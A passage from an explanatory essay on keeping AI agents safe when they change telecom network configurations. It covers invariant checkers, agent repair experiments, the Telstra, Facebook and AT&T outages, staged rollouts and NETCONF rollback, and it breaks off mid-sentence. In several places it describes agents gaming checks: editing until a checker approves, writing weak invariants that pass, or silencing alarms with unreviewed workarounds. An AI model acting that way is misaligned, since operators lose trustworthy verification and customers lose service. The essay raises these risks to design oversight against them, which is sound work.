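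Suppose a small network has three routers in a row: an access router A, a core router C and a distribution router D. (The network and its numbers are invented.) D has learned six routes from a neighbouring network through BGP. Two of them lead to servers that customers need, and a filter called SERVERS lets only those two into OSPF. This is the line in D's configuration:

```
redistribute bgp 65001 subnets route-map SERVERS
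```

An agent tidying the file proposes to drop the filter:

```
redistribute bgp 65001 subnets
```

As at Rogers, D lets every route through when there is no filter. D has learned six routes from BGP. The filter lets only two of them into OSPF, but without it, C and A receive all six. The operator has written two invariants: A must be able to reach both servers, and D may pass at most three routes from BGP into OSPF.

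| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Routes D passes into OSPF | 2 | 6 |
| A can reach both servers | Holds | Holds |
| \|E\| ≤ 3 | Holds | Fails |

Only one of the two invariants, the cap on routes, catches the deletion. A can still reach everything it could reach before, so a check that tested only reachability would approve the change. The calculation doesn't show that too many routes can exhaust a router's memory, so someone had to know that, choose a limit and write it down.

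The test also needs realistic input. The neighbour's routes aren't in the operator's configuration files, so someone has to supply them. If the test included only the two server routes, E would contain two routes with or without the filter, and the cap would hold. Symbolic verifiers can avoid this problem by treating the neighbour's announcements and any link failures as unknowns, then using a solver to search for a combination that breaks an invariant. In this example, a solver could find that any four announced routes break the cap once the filter is gone.

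### Who writes the invariants?

Software can extract invariants from a configuration that already works. For Cornetto, Protogeros and colleagues extracted an average of about 12,700 per network this way. An operator could do the same with today's network and flag any change that breaks one of them. But if today's configuration contains a mistake, the mistake becomes an invariant too. The software also finds only the kinds of property it looks for, and none of Cornetto's four kinds counts routes. One of them, isolation, records which blocks of addresses a router can't reach. It could still catch the deletion on D, because A would gain access to four blocks that the filter had kept it from reaching. But if A already reached those blocks through a catch-all route towards D, its access wouldn't change, and the deletion would break none of the extracted invariants.

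A language model can write an invariant from an engineer's request. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 writes a routing rule and, separately, a formal statement of what the rule should do. The engineer reads the statement, and Batfish checks whether the rule matches it. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt, but the test covered only three routers with simple policies.

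A correct rule can still do harm if it is put in the wrong place. Routers apply the first rule that matches, so a new rule at the top of a list may accept a route that an overlapping older rule would have rejected. Such overlaps are common. In a large cloud network, 69 of 237 access lists contained at least one. Mondal and colleagues' system finds a route that two placements would treat differently and has the engineer choose the right result. Even a better model would need the engineer to choose, because the original request doesn't specify which result is right.

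Models can also write invariants that are too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an example from ordinary software, in which a model wrote a specification for a program that swaps upper- and lower-case letters. The verifier confirmed that the program met the specification, but the specification allowed any result for some inputs. The verifier also accepted an empty specification. When researchers made 33 faulty versions of the program, the model's specification caught 36% of them, while an exact one caught 94%. An agent that writes both a network change and its invariants could likewise pass verification because the invariants are too weak, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

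Testing a model's rules against evidence makes them much more accurate. Hè and Apostolaki had a model write 121 of the 128 logical rules that their tool, TypoNet, uses to describe how a network behaves. A second component searched for evidence against each rule and sent failed rules back for repair. The finished rules agreed with 97.4% of the behaviour held back for testing. Without this checking, agreement was 41%.

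However, evidence can test only rules about what a network does, not what it should do. No measurement on D would show that the operator wants a cap of three. Engineers therefore need to write or review the most important invariants, and the agent that proposes changes shouldn't have permission to edit them.

### Giving an agent a checker

In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let agents call Batfish while working on Cornetto's problems. The fix score below is the share of requirements the agent restored, and the regression rate is the share it newly broke, both out of all requirements broken before or after its repair.

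| Agent's model | Checker while working | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

The checker cut new damage by about 70% for GPT-5 mini and by about half for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5 mini also repaired less, which Asadli and colleagues attribute to more cautious editing. On a live network, avoiding new damage would usually justify making fewer repairs. The drop in repairs may also be avoidable, because GPT-5 mini reached a fix score of 49.1% with the same low regression rate when it received the whole problem at the start instead of fetching files as it went.

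These results probably overstate how well the checker would work for an operator. Batfish tested the agents' drafts against the same requirements that the researchers later used to score them, whereas an operator's list of invariants will have gaps. On the other hand, the checker's findings were only advisory. An agent could submit a repair that Batfish had just shown to be harmful, which a gate enforcing the check would have blocked.

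The repair agents tended to use all 30 of their allowed steps rather than finish early. More steps generally improved the fix scores, but they also raised Qwen3.5-9B's regression rate. Because agents often run out of steps, an operator needs a rule for what happens when they do. The system in this experiment submitted whatever the agent had done so far, but discarding that work would be safer on a live network.

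In Aether, a system from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, agents check changes that someone else has made. They read the purpose of a change, assess its likely effects, write a test plan and run the tests on a digital twin, using Batfish and other tools. A person makes the final decision. Across eight invented scenarios, Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes. Its lowest rate was 60%, for a fault in a backup path.

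Aether also raised many false alarms. Only 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty. Since the tests used equal numbers of good and faulty changes, Aether must have blocked roughly half of the good ones. If only five changes in 100 were faulty (an invented figure), it would block about 50 good changes along with those five, and engineers might stop taking its warnings seriously.

Auge and colleagues also replayed two real incidents from a large internet provider on a 25-router laboratory copy of the network. In the first, routers copied routes between two parts of the network and back again, which created loops. In the second, a router announced a large block of addresses without having routes to all of them, and half the traffic was lost. Aether rejected both faulty changes in every run, taking six to seven minutes on average.

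Even so, some of the agents' test plans left out essential tests. For the first incident, 25% of the plans didn't test whether traffic crossed the network from end to end. For the second, 11% didn't check that certain routes were absent. Other tests in those plans happened to catch the same faults. An operator could make the essential tests compulsory and let agents add more.

It is easy to forget to test that a connection fails when it should, because a successful connection usually looks like good news. Liu and colleagues show the agent including such a test in the NetConfArena run where one command erased another. Before finishing, it sent test packets from three routers. Two had to receive replies, and the third had to receive none.

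### What the calculation leaves out

Routers from different manufacturers can respond differently to the same situation. Batfish relies on people to write its translation of each manufacturer's commands, and Hè and Apostolaki point out that a mistake in that translation causes errors in every answer without warning. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using verification tools was that the tools didn't support the features in their networks.

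Routers don't always behave as the official standards specify. For one BGP feature, the standard tells routers to compare two values in a certain order, but the routing software FRR compares them in the opposite order. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever therefore had coding agents correct a verifier wherever its predictions differed from Batfish's or from the behavior of emulated routers. They tested this on three features that the verifier didn't support. All six runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 converged and cost $19 to $42 each, while the runs with the smaller Haiku 4.5 failed on all three features.

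Converging meant agreeing with the reference on all of the 544 to 648 tests, which doesn't prove that the verifier is correct. In most runs, a second agent found new errors after the verifier had passed the original tests. For two of the features, the reference was Batfish itself, so the new verifier could have reproduced Batfish's mistakes. The verifiers also varied in speed. On a network of 18 routers, one agent's version completed a query in 0.16 seconds, while another's hadn't finished after 20 minutes.

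Batfish doesn't model traffic, so it can't detect when a path exists but is too congested to use. Aether adds a simulator that estimates delay and packet loss, but its estimates depend on a forecast of demand. A forecast based on an ordinary day could miss the surge when millions of phones reconnect after an outage.

Most calculations also describe the network after it has settled. Suppose an agent moves a route from one router to another. The starting and final states may both be safe, but customers lose service if the first router withdraws the route before the second announces it. Bilal and colleagues consider such temporary violations the real challenge in changing a network. To catch them, a checker has to test the states in between, and the agent has to make the edits in the order tested.

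Finally, the files may not match the live network, for example because an engineer made an emergency edit without recording it. Hè and Apostolaki warn that a model of a busy network can be out of date within hours, and may then be used to certify a property that no longer holds. They consider this worse than having no model. A system that commits changes can reduce the risk by comparing the live configuration with the tested one just before it acts, and refusing to proceed if they differ. The comparison would miss a fault or a neighbour's new route that doesn't appear in either configuration.

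### Facebook's failed check

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. The command was meant to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links those data centres. Facebook had a tool to audit such commands, but a bug prevented the tool from stopping this one, according to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021). The company didn't describe the bug or say whether a person or a program issued the command.

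Another safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which help browsers find its services, were programmed to withdraw their BGP routes if they couldn't reach the data centres. This makes sense when one site has a fault, because traffic can go to another. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the name servers withdrew their routes. They were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer find them.

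Facebook's engineers lost both normal and backup access to the network, and the name server failure broke many of their diagnostic tools. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook had practised for large failures and used that experience to restore the load gradually, but it had never simulated losing the whole backbone.

Experts interviewed by Communications of the ACM didn't regard the bug as the main cause. Johnny Young, a security specialist who had worked on IBM's cloud, was alarmed that the audit tool could be a single point of failure. He argued that if Facebook's account was right, an intruder could have taken down the global network with one router command. His criticism is fair, because the bug explains why nothing stopped the command but not why one command could disconnect everything.

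Facebook didn't attribute the command to a language-model agent, so any lesson for agents is an inference. An agent that issues many more commands than a person would probably run into a rare bug in the checker sooner. Operators can look for such bugs by regularly giving the checker changes they know are harmful. Hè and Apostolaki did this when they planted 50 wrong rules in TypoNet, which caught 48. Operators can also block every change when the checker crashes, but this wouldn't stop a harmful change that the checker wrongly approved, so they also need a limit that doesn't depend on the checker, such as an account that can change only one region.

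### Why use a checker that makes mistakes?

An imperfect check can still remove whole classes of error. If an invariant forbids routing loops, the checker can look for them at every router and for every block of addresses, which no human reviewer could do.

The errors that pre-deployment checks can catch are common. *Astragalus* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that misconfigurations caused 35.4% of incidents at one large cloud provider over five years. Verification there usually takes less than three minutes. Finding and repairing the fault by hand took more than ten minutes in 45.8% of incidents, and five hours in the worst case.

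Astragalus repairs network configuration errors without a language model. It identifies suspicious lines, tries edits based on the settings of similar routers, and verifies each edit with a fast checker. It can work even if most of the edits are wrong, because the checker rejects bad ones before they reach a router. It repaired 97.5% of the incidents that the researchers created by planting errors in a real network's configuration. It also found valid repairs for seven recent problems in a much larger production network, each in under six minutes.

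But a repair can pass the checks and still be wrong. Gu and colleagues describe an older tool that restored a lost connection by adding a fixed route around the fault and left the fault in place. An agent that keeps editing until the checker approves may find similar shortcuts, or a gap in the invariants. It helps to keep some tests hidden from the agent and run them only on its final draft.

An operator could also trust a pass too much. If a pass lowered a change's risk score, the change might skip the laboratory test that would have revealed a memory problem. A pass should lower the score only for the kinds of harm the checker tested. In the example with router D, a pass on reachability would not justify skipping the test of how many routes the core can hold.

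## What decides how far a bad change spreads?

Some bad changes will pass every check. The damage then depends on how many devices and services a change can reach before someone stops it. In July 2026, staff at the Australian operator Telstra restarted one timing unit in Melbourne, and by breakfast calls were failing across the country.

### A restart that set the date back to 2006

Equipment in a mobile network has to keep the same date and time, partly because the digital certificates that devices use to identify each other are valid only between certain dates. Devices get the time from servers through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Telstra's mobile core got the time from three sites, in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

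On 8 July, staff replaced the chassis of the Melbourne unit to repair its power supply and switched the unit back on at 2:50 a.m. A card inside, which reads the time from GPS satellites, restarted with a date in November 2006, and the unit began passing that date on, according to Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026). Telstra commissioned the review, and senators questioned how independent it would be, but its findings are harsh and the company accepts them.

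GPS satellites don't broadcast the year. They broadcast a week number, w, that runs from 0 to 1,023 and then returns to zero. The receiver has to work out the date:

date = January 1980 + (1,024k + w) weeks

Here k is the number of times the counter has returned to zero, which was two by 2026. The Melbourne card lacked a firmware update and used k = 1, so its date was 1,024 weeks (19.6 years) too early. It apparently kept the right date while it stayed on, which hid the fault until the restart.

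Around 4 a.m., the programs that register phones on Telstra's 4G network began to reset. Phones lost their connections and tried to reconnect, but the remaining programs couldn't handle them all. At its peak, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions, Telstra chief executive Vicki Brady told parliament in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*. Information Age put the number of customers affected at 8.8 million in *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million user outage*.

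Telstra isolated the unit at 7:11, and most calls and data services were working by 10:00, but some faults lasted until 11 July. During the outage, 59,321 emergency calls connected and 611 ran into an error, by Telstra's corrected count. Many phones switched to another operator's network, which phones at Rogers often failed to do. Rival networks carried about 3,200 more emergency calls from Telstra customers than usual.

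### How the clocks came to agree on the wrong date

NTP ranks clocks by their distance from a reference. An atomic clock or GPS receiver is stratum 0, a server connected directly to one is stratum 1, a server that copies a stratum 1 server is stratum 2, and so on. A device with several sources chooses mainly by how well they agree and how precise they are, and prefers a lower stratum if they are otherwise equal.

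Telstra's design from 2010 distributed time through a strict hierarchy. Three stratum 1 clocks at Australia's National Measurement Institute fed two stratum 2 servers, in Sydney and Melbourne. Those fed three stratum 3 servers, one at each site, which gave the time to the rest of the mobile core.

Telstra replaced the hardware in 2020 and weakened this design in two ways. Stratum 3 servers could no longer take time from the stratum 2 server in their own chassis, so the ones in Sydney and Melbourne each depended entirely on the other city. Telstra also switched the servers to peering, which let each one take time from any source it could find, including servers below it. This made a loop possible, where a server's own time could return to it through other servers and look like independent confirmation.

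Technology Audit Partners doesn't trace every server's choices on the night, but its account implies roughly this sequence:

1. Staff switched off the Melbourne chassis. This also turned off Melbourne's stratum 2 server, the only one that Sydney's stratum 3 server could use.
2. The Melbourne unit came back with the 2006 date. It was taking time directly from its GPS card, so it ranked as stratum 1, level with the national clocks.
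3. Devices that copied Melbourne became stratum 2. Because of peering, they could now offer the wrong date to other servers, with the same rank as the servers meant to do that job.
4. Those servers passed the date on in turn. A device comparing several sources saw more and more of them agree on 2006.
5. Once most of its sources agreed, the device accepted the date.

A simplified case shows the turning point. Suppose a device asks all three sites for the date and believes the majority:

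| | Melbourne | Sydney | Perth | Device accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne restarts | 2006 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Sydney copies the wrong date | 2006 | 2006 | 2026 | 2006 |
| Perth copies it too | 2006 | 2006 | 2006 | 2006 |

Only one clock failed, but the device counted its error two and then three times. If each clock had a 1% chance of being wrong (an invented figure) and the clocks were independent, at least two of the three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If any one wrong clock can make the others wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong rises to about 3%, which is worse than the 1% chance with a single clock.

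On a mailing list for Australian network engineers, Mark (2026) argued in *Telstra outage?* that with five time servers, the others might have outvoted the first bad one. This is plausible if the five get their time from independent sources. If they copy one another, adding servers would only have increased the number that agreed on the wrong time.

### A workaround that nobody recorded

The Melbourne unit wasn't supposed to rely on its GPS card. In October 2025, its stratum 3 server was losing contact with Sydney several times a day and setting off alarms, so staff connected the server to the card. They didn't pursue the more worrying cause of the alarms, which was an existing timing loop. The server had at times dropped to stratum 5, which meant it was taking time from a device further down the hierarchy. Technology Audit Partners found no review of the workaround and no ticket to investigate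 the lost connection.

The workaround also invalidated Telstra's earlier decision not to update the card's firmware. Telstra had received a notice about the firmware in 2022 and judged the update unnecessary because the card wasn't in use, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). A reminder arrived in January 2026, three months after the card had come into use, but Telstra reached the same conclusion because its records still showed the card as unused.

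At Rogers, a dangerous change escaped scrutiny partly because its risk was scored "Low". Telstra gave the Melbourne work its highest risk rating, but the work was still approved locally, and staff didn't check beforehand what was running on the unit. The technical review of the method of procedure was inadequate. Brady told the Senate that the maintenance team had followed the correct procedure, which doesn't contradict the reviewers' view that the procedure was not good enough. Nobody had to check the date after the restart, although the unit's main job was to provide the correct date.

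The missing records also slowed the response. The only description of the unit's configuration was on the unit itself. Its alarms didn't appear on the screens that staff watch around the clock, and the support team couldn't tell that anyone had worked on it that night. The two engineers who had done the work were on a compulsory rest break by the time the effects became known.

Technology Audit Partners describes people making these decisions and mentions no AI agent. An agent with read access to the unit might have done better at some of the work. For example, it could have compared the live settings with the design every night and reported that a stratum 3 server had become stratum 1. But an agent that relied on the documents would have been misled, just as the maintenance team was. An agent that operators judged by how quickly it silenced alarms might well have chosen the same workaround.

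### Functions that every site depends on

Technology Audit Partners calls timing a "sovereign function", which Telstra's *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage* explains as a function so critical that its failure could cause a network-wide outage. The reviewers' list of these functions also includes BGP and OSPF, the domain name system, IP address assignment, firewalls and software licensing. They consider Telstra's failure to treat timing as a sovereign function an underlying cause of most of the other problems they found.

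*An Overview of Principles, Enablers, Metrics and Emerging Technologies for Resilient Networks* (Chemalamarri, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Owen and colleagues, who attribute most recent network failures to misconfigured sovereign functions. The outages at Rogers and Facebook fit this description, since BGP, one such function, played a part in both.

Other equipment automatically acts on the output of all these functions. A broken antenna, by contrast, affects the phones near it. A time server that stops may do little harm for a while, because devices can use another one. A time server that keeps running but gives the wrong time is more dangerous, because nothing prompts devices to switch. This is why the reviewers say that neither spare equipment nor dividing the network by geography is enough. Telstra's three sites were in cities hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart,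 but they accepted information from each other.

Identical equipment is a second way for a failure to spread. The Sydney and Perth units needed the same firmware update as Melbourne's, so they could have failed in the same way after a restart even if they had never exchanged the time. Standard configurations have a similar weakness. Chemalamarri and colleagues recommend keeping one authoritative model of the network from which automation tools generate every device's settings. This prevents the kind of undocumented difference that misled Telstra, but an error in the model can reach every device configured from it.

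### One controller, many devices

A program can also spread a mistake to devices that never communicate, by sending the same bad instruction to each. *Decentralized cloud WAN traffic engineering with BlastShield* (Krishnaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a global outage of this kind at Microsoft, involving the central controller that directed traffic between its data centres. One bug removed all the controller's routes, a second, in the fallback system, made the resulting congestion worse, and a third delayed recovery. The paper defines blast radius as the customer traffic at risk when a controller fails, so such a controller has a large blast radius even when it is working correctly.

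An agent with accounts on many devices is in a similar position, although this is an inference, since the controller was conventional software. Giving each region its own agent helps less if the agents share a model and manuals, because they may all make the same mistake. An agent's blast radius therefore includes every device it can change and every device that would act on what those devices send out.

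### The arithmetic of a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an operator applies a change to a small part of the network, watches it for a while and continues only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the change is harmful. If N customers depend on the network and a full outage lasts T hours, changing everything at once costs

E_all = N × T

customer-hours of lost service. With a first stage covering a fraction f of customers for t hours, and a probability d of detecting the fault there, the expected loss is

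E_staged = N × f × t + (1 − d) × N × T

The first term is the harm to customers in the first stage. The second is the harm to everyone if the operator misses the fault and carries on. In this example, the 12 million customers and 26-hour outage come from Rogers, while the first stage of 1% of customers for 15 minutes and the 90% chance of detection are invented.

| Outcome for a harmful change | Customer-hours lost |
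|---|---|
| Change everything at once | 312,000,000 |
| Staged, fault caught | 30,000 |
| Staged, fault missed | 312,030,000 |
| Staged, expected loss | 31,230,000 |

Staging cuts the expected loss by about 90%. Nearly all of what remains comes from the one case in ten where the operator misses the fault. Halving the size of the first stage would save only 15,000 customer-hours, whereas raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% would save 15.6 million. Waiting another 15 minutes costs 30,000 customer-hours if the change is bad, so it is worthwhile if it improves detection by even a hundredth of a percentage point. (This leaves out the cost of delaying good changes, which matters when a change is urgent.)

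A 90% detection rate may be hard to reach at night, when most maintenance happens. The first stage covers 120,000 customers. If one in 1,000 of them makes a call during those 15 minutes, that is 120 calls. If 1% of calls normally fail, the operator expects about one failure, and a fault that tripled the rate would produce about four, a difference that could easily be chance. At midday, with 20 times as many calls, the same fault would raise the count from 24 to 72, which is hard to miss. At Telstra, too, the damage became obvious only as people woke up. Night work disrupts fewer customers, but the low traffic makes faults harder to detect, so an operator might start a change at night and leave the later stages until there is enough traffic to judge the first.

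More stages help if each provides a new chance to notice the fault. If a second stage of 10% for 15 minutes also caught 90% of the faults that the first missed, the expected loss would fall to about 3.2 million customer-hours. But the second stage may miss a fault for the same reason as the first, for example because nobody is measuring emergency calls.

### When the first device can reach the rest

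The formula holds only if a fault in the first stage stays there. It didn't at Telstra, which had restarted only one of three timing units, or at Rogers, which had edited only the first of its three distribution routers when the core failed.

Let q be the probability that a fault escapes from the first stage through something shared, and assume that an escaped fault causes the full outage:

E = (1 − q) × E_staged + q × E_all

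With the numbers above, a q of 10% raises the expected loss from 31 million to 59 million customer-hours. When q is 1, the expected loss is 312 million customer-hours, and staging does not reduce it. A change to a sovereign function can have a q close to 1 even though the engineer or agent changes only one machine.

Waiting a fixed time after each change doesn't reliably stop a bad one from spreading. After 15 minutes, Rogers had already lost its core network, while Telstra's phones were still connecting normally because the first programs didn't reset until about 70 minutes after the restart. An agent watching only call failures would have approved Telstra's Melbourne change at that point.

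Checking the unit's date could have caught the fault at once. Technology Audit Partners recommends that every method of procedure confirm that the equipment is doing its job again. This check is most useful before other devices start using the equipment's information, so an operator can stage the spread of that information as well as the edits. For example, an operator could bring a time server back with its clients blocked, compare its date with several independent clocks, and then let a few unimportant devices use it. For a router, the operator could inspect the routes it would send before allowing its neighbours to accept them.

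### Dividing the network into independent parts

An operator can lower q by building boundaries that faults can't cross. If the 12 million customers were split into ten equal regions and a missed fault could affect only one, the expected loss in the staged example would fall from 31 million to about 3.2 million customer-hours. An agent would undo that benefit by making the same change in all ten regions on one night.

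Cloud companies have divided their networks into slices and given each slice its own traffic controller, which takes its own measurements and shares nothing with the others. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports a drawback of this design on a large commercial network. The controllers' estimates of demand differed by more than 10% for a quarter of all pairs of locations, and small differences could produce very different plans.

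In one example, 150 gigabits per second must cross the network by two possible paths. The first controller puts 100 on the northern path and 50 on the southern, while the second plans for the reverse. Where the northern path enters the second slice, 100 gigabits per second arrive at a link where the second controller has allowed for 50. Such mismatches could overload links by more than 30%. Keeping 30% of every link free would absorb the extra traffic but cost too much. Requiring the controllers to use the same estimates would bring back the shared dependency, because one faulty estimate could affect every slice.

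Devraj and colleagues instead change the calculation so that controllers with similar measurements reach similar plans by themselves. They add a penalty based on the square of the traffic on each path. If two paths are equally good, a standard optimiser may pick any split of the 150 gigabits. With the penalty, it must minimise x² + (150 − x)², where x is the traffic on one path, so it puts 75 on each. A controller that estimates 152 will put 76 on each, which is close enough. In their evaluation, this reduced the congestion from disagreements by a factor of 14, and a better way of drawing the slices reduced the blast radius by 79%. The method suits traffic planning, where small differences are tolerable, but it wouldn't help with a deleted filter.

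Decentralised control can also be faster than central control. In *A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN*, Krentsel, Saran and colleagues (2024) report that their decentralised design settled on new routes more quickly than a centralised one.

Mobile operators can also run separate cores, as Rogers is doing at great expense for its mobile and fixed services. Janzen, Bloessl and Hollick (*Island-Ready 5G Deployments*, 2026) say most operators probably have five or fewer 5G cores per country. In a model of France with very reliable links, they found that an operator would need at least ten cores for 99.99% availability (about 53 minutes of downtime a year) and 45 for 99.999% (about five minutes). Running 45 full cores would be expensive, so they propose standby cores that start up only when an area loses contact with the rest of the network.

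The model of the 45-core design covers broken links and failed cores, but not bad changes. The design copies subscriber records to every core and keeps the copies synchronised so that a phone can use any core. If an agent wrote a wrong setting into those records, all 45 cores would receive it and fail together. An operator could delay copying to a few cores so that they keep older, correct records during an incident, but those cores would also receive updates about new customers and cancelled SIM cards late.

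A cheaper way to separate services is to give each one its own routing table within a single router, so that a bad route in one table doesn't enter another. Chemalamarri and colleagues note that each table uses processor time and memory, which can mean slower restarts, longer maintenance windows and more upgrades. Because the tables share the router, a flood that exhausts its memory could still affect them all.

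Even when a configuration change is confined to one region, traffic can carry its effects into others. In June 2020, a leased fibre circuit failed in the southeastern United States, and T-Mobile's backup arrangements didn't absorb the loss. The resulting traffic overload grew and spread beyond the region, according to CircleID's *Big Regional Network Outages* (2020). To contain that kind of failure, an operator has to limit how much extra load one region can send to another, even if this means turning away some calls in the region that failed.

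### Rate limits and automatic stops

If each change affects only its own device, a rate limit caps the damage in a simple way:

devices affected = changes per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

Telstra took 90 minutes to notice its first alarms. In that time, an agent limited to ten changes an hour could make 15 bad ones, while an agent making 1,000 an hour could make 1,500. The limit would also slow an urgent repair across thousands of devices, so operators may want a way to raise it without giving the agent control over it. A limit would not have prevented the failure at Telstra, which a single change caused.

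Devices can also limit what they accept, a protection Rogers lacked for routes. A device could, for example, refuse to move its clock by more than an hour without confirmation, which would have stopped a jump to 2006. But after a long power cut, a device with this limit may restart with the wrong date and then reject the correct one.

An automatic stop halts a rollout when a measurement crosses a threshold. It reacts faster than a person and works at any hour, but it needs a measurement that the fault can't corrupt. For example, if a change wrongly sets servers' clocks to 2006, and the program that compares failures before and after the change relies on those clocks, it may date the new failures to 2006 and detect no increase.

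An automatic stop can make a fault worse. Suppose each time server shuts itself down when it disagrees with the majority. That rule is sensible while only one server is wrong, but once most of them agreed on 2006, it would shut down the servers that still had the right date. Facebook's name servers followed a similar rule when they removed themselves from the internet. It is safer for an automatic stop to freeze further changes and call an engineer than to switch off equipment, unless the operator has tested what happens when every site triggers the stop at once.

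## Can a bad change be undone?

On 22 February 2024, the US operator AT&T Mobility reversed a bad change in about two hours but needed more than 12 hours to restore full service. Restoring a device's old settings is often quick, but repairing the damage done while the wrong settings were live can take much longer, and some of it can't be repaired.

### Two hours to reverse, twelve to recover

At 2:42 a.m. Central time, during a routine maintenance window, an AT&T employee put a new piece of equipment into service to add capacity. Its configuration was wrong, and nobody had done the peer review AT&T's procedures required. The next device lacked a control that would have contained the error, so it passed the resulting traffic further into the network. This triggered Protection Mode, an automatic shutdown meant to stop faults from spreading to other systems. By 2:45, the network had disconnected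 every phone from AT&T's voice and 5G data services.

The US communications regulator, the FCC, reported in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) that the outage affected more than 125 million registered devices, blocked over 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to 911 centres. Only phones that switched to another operator's masts could still reach 911.

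AT&T prioritized FirstNet, its service for police, fire and ambulance crews, and restored its infrastructure by 5:00 a.m. About three quarters of AT&T's mobile customers could connect by then, according to a company statement in the Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* (2024). But registrations didn't return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and some 911 calls failed throughout the afternoon.

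The delay came from phones trying to register with the mobile core again. Registration requests are normally spread out, but Protection Mode had disconnected every phone, so they all tried to register at once when AT&T lifted it. The FCC found that the requests far exceeded what AT&T's systems could handle.

Retries can prolong such a surge. Suppose, for illustration, that a system can register 10,000 phones a second and a million try at once. If every phone keeps its place in the queue, the system finishes in 100 seconds. But if phones time out after ten seconds and send a new request, 100,000 connect and the other 900,000 join the queue again. The system then spends the next 90 seconds at full capacity processing abandoned requests, so it connects almost nobody while new requests pile up.

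An operator can avoid this congestion by letting phones back in gradually, as Rogers did in 2022. AT&T's engineers had to turn off access to congested systems and reboot equipment. The FCC concluded that AT&T had set up Protection Mode without preparing to recover from it, and that registration systems with more capacity would have shortened the outage.

Employees made the mistake at AT&T, so any lesson for agents is an inference. An agent that removed the faulty equipment a minute after the shutdown would have saved nearly two hours, but all those phones would still have had to register. If most calls were still failing after the rollback, the agent might also have mistaken the effects of the surge for a failed rollback and tried another repair, such as restarting the registration system. That would have disconnected the customers who had just got back on.

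### How a router returns to its earlier settings

In the simplest form of rollback, an engineer or agent saves a copy of the configuration before a change and reloads it if the change goes wrong. This works only if someone can still reach the router and knows which copy was good.

Before a change in NETCONF's candidate configuration, the draft copy, takes effect, a client can abandon it with one command that resets the draft to match the running configuration. The router also discards uncommitted edits when the client releases its lock on the draft or loses its connection. If the router can't apply every edit when the client commits the draft, it must apply none.

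For the minutes after the commit, NETCONF offers a confirmed commit, which the router reverses unless it receives a confirmation in time. (The name is confusing, because a "confirmed" commit is one that still needs confirming.) In the NETCONF standard, RFC 6241, Enns and colleagues define it to work like this:

1. The client locks the configuration and prepares the edit in the candidate.
2. It sends a commit marked as confirmed, with a time limit if it wants something other than the default of 600 seconds. This command allows two minutes:

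```
<commit>
  <confirmed/>
  <confirm-timeout>120</confirm-timeout>
</commit>
```

3. The router applies the new settings, keeps the old ones and starts a timer.
4. The client tests the network.
5. If the tests pass, the client sends an ordinary commit, which makes the change permanent. If they fail, it sends a cancel command, and the router restores the old settings at once.
6. If the router receives neither command before the deadline, it restores the old settings by itself.

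The router also restores its previous settings if it reboots or if the client's session ends before the confirmation. Nokia and Juniper routers use the same ten-minute default. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that the automatic rollback can restore access when the change has cut it off. The main advantage over a saved copy is that nobody has to reach the router.

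An agent could still defeat the protection by accident. Each further confirmed commit restarts the timer, so an agent that keeps making changes can prolong the trial indefinitely. The final, confirming commit may also include new, untested edits. Once that commit succeeds, this mechanism can't reverse it, as a proposed correction on the IETF's mailing list for the standard makes explicit.

### A ten-minute timer and a two-minute failure

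At Rogers, the core began to fail two minutes after engineers deleted the filter, and it stopped processing traffic 15 minutes after the deletion. If the engineers had used a confirmed commit with the default ten-minute limit, the router would have restored the filter at 4:53 a.m., eight minutes after the core began to fail and five minutes before it stopped processing traffic.

The router would then have stopped copying internet routes into OSPF and withdrawn the ones it had already sent. The core might have recovered if its routers still had enough memory and processor capacity to handle the withdrawals. If any had already crashed, staff would have had to restart them. Phones that had lost service would have had to register again, and emergency calls that had failed in those eight minutes would still have failed.

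A two-minute limit would have restored the filter just as the trouble began. The router might have acted sooner, because the engineer lost the connection at 4:43 and a lost session also triggers the reversal. But the router has to detect that the session has ended, which may take time, and must still be working well enough to reload its settings.

A short limit leaves less time for tests, though, and a fault like Telstra's takes more than an hour to affect phones. An operator could set a two-hour limit and have a monitor cancel the change as soon as it detected a problem. But if the change cut the monitor off from the router, the bad settings could stay live for the full two hours.

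With the default time limit, a confirmed commit would have reversed AT&T's change at 2:52, seven minutes after the phones lost service. But AT&T had added new equipment rather than changing a setting on an existing router. Restoring the earlier settings on that equipment would have helped only if they kept the equipment out of the network.

### What the old settings don't bring back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist, the agent must have permission to write it back without another person's help, and no outside person or system can have seen or acted on the changed state. A live edit to a router often fails the third condition because other routers act on its new routes within seconds.

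They sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. (The telecom examples are illustrations, not theirs.)

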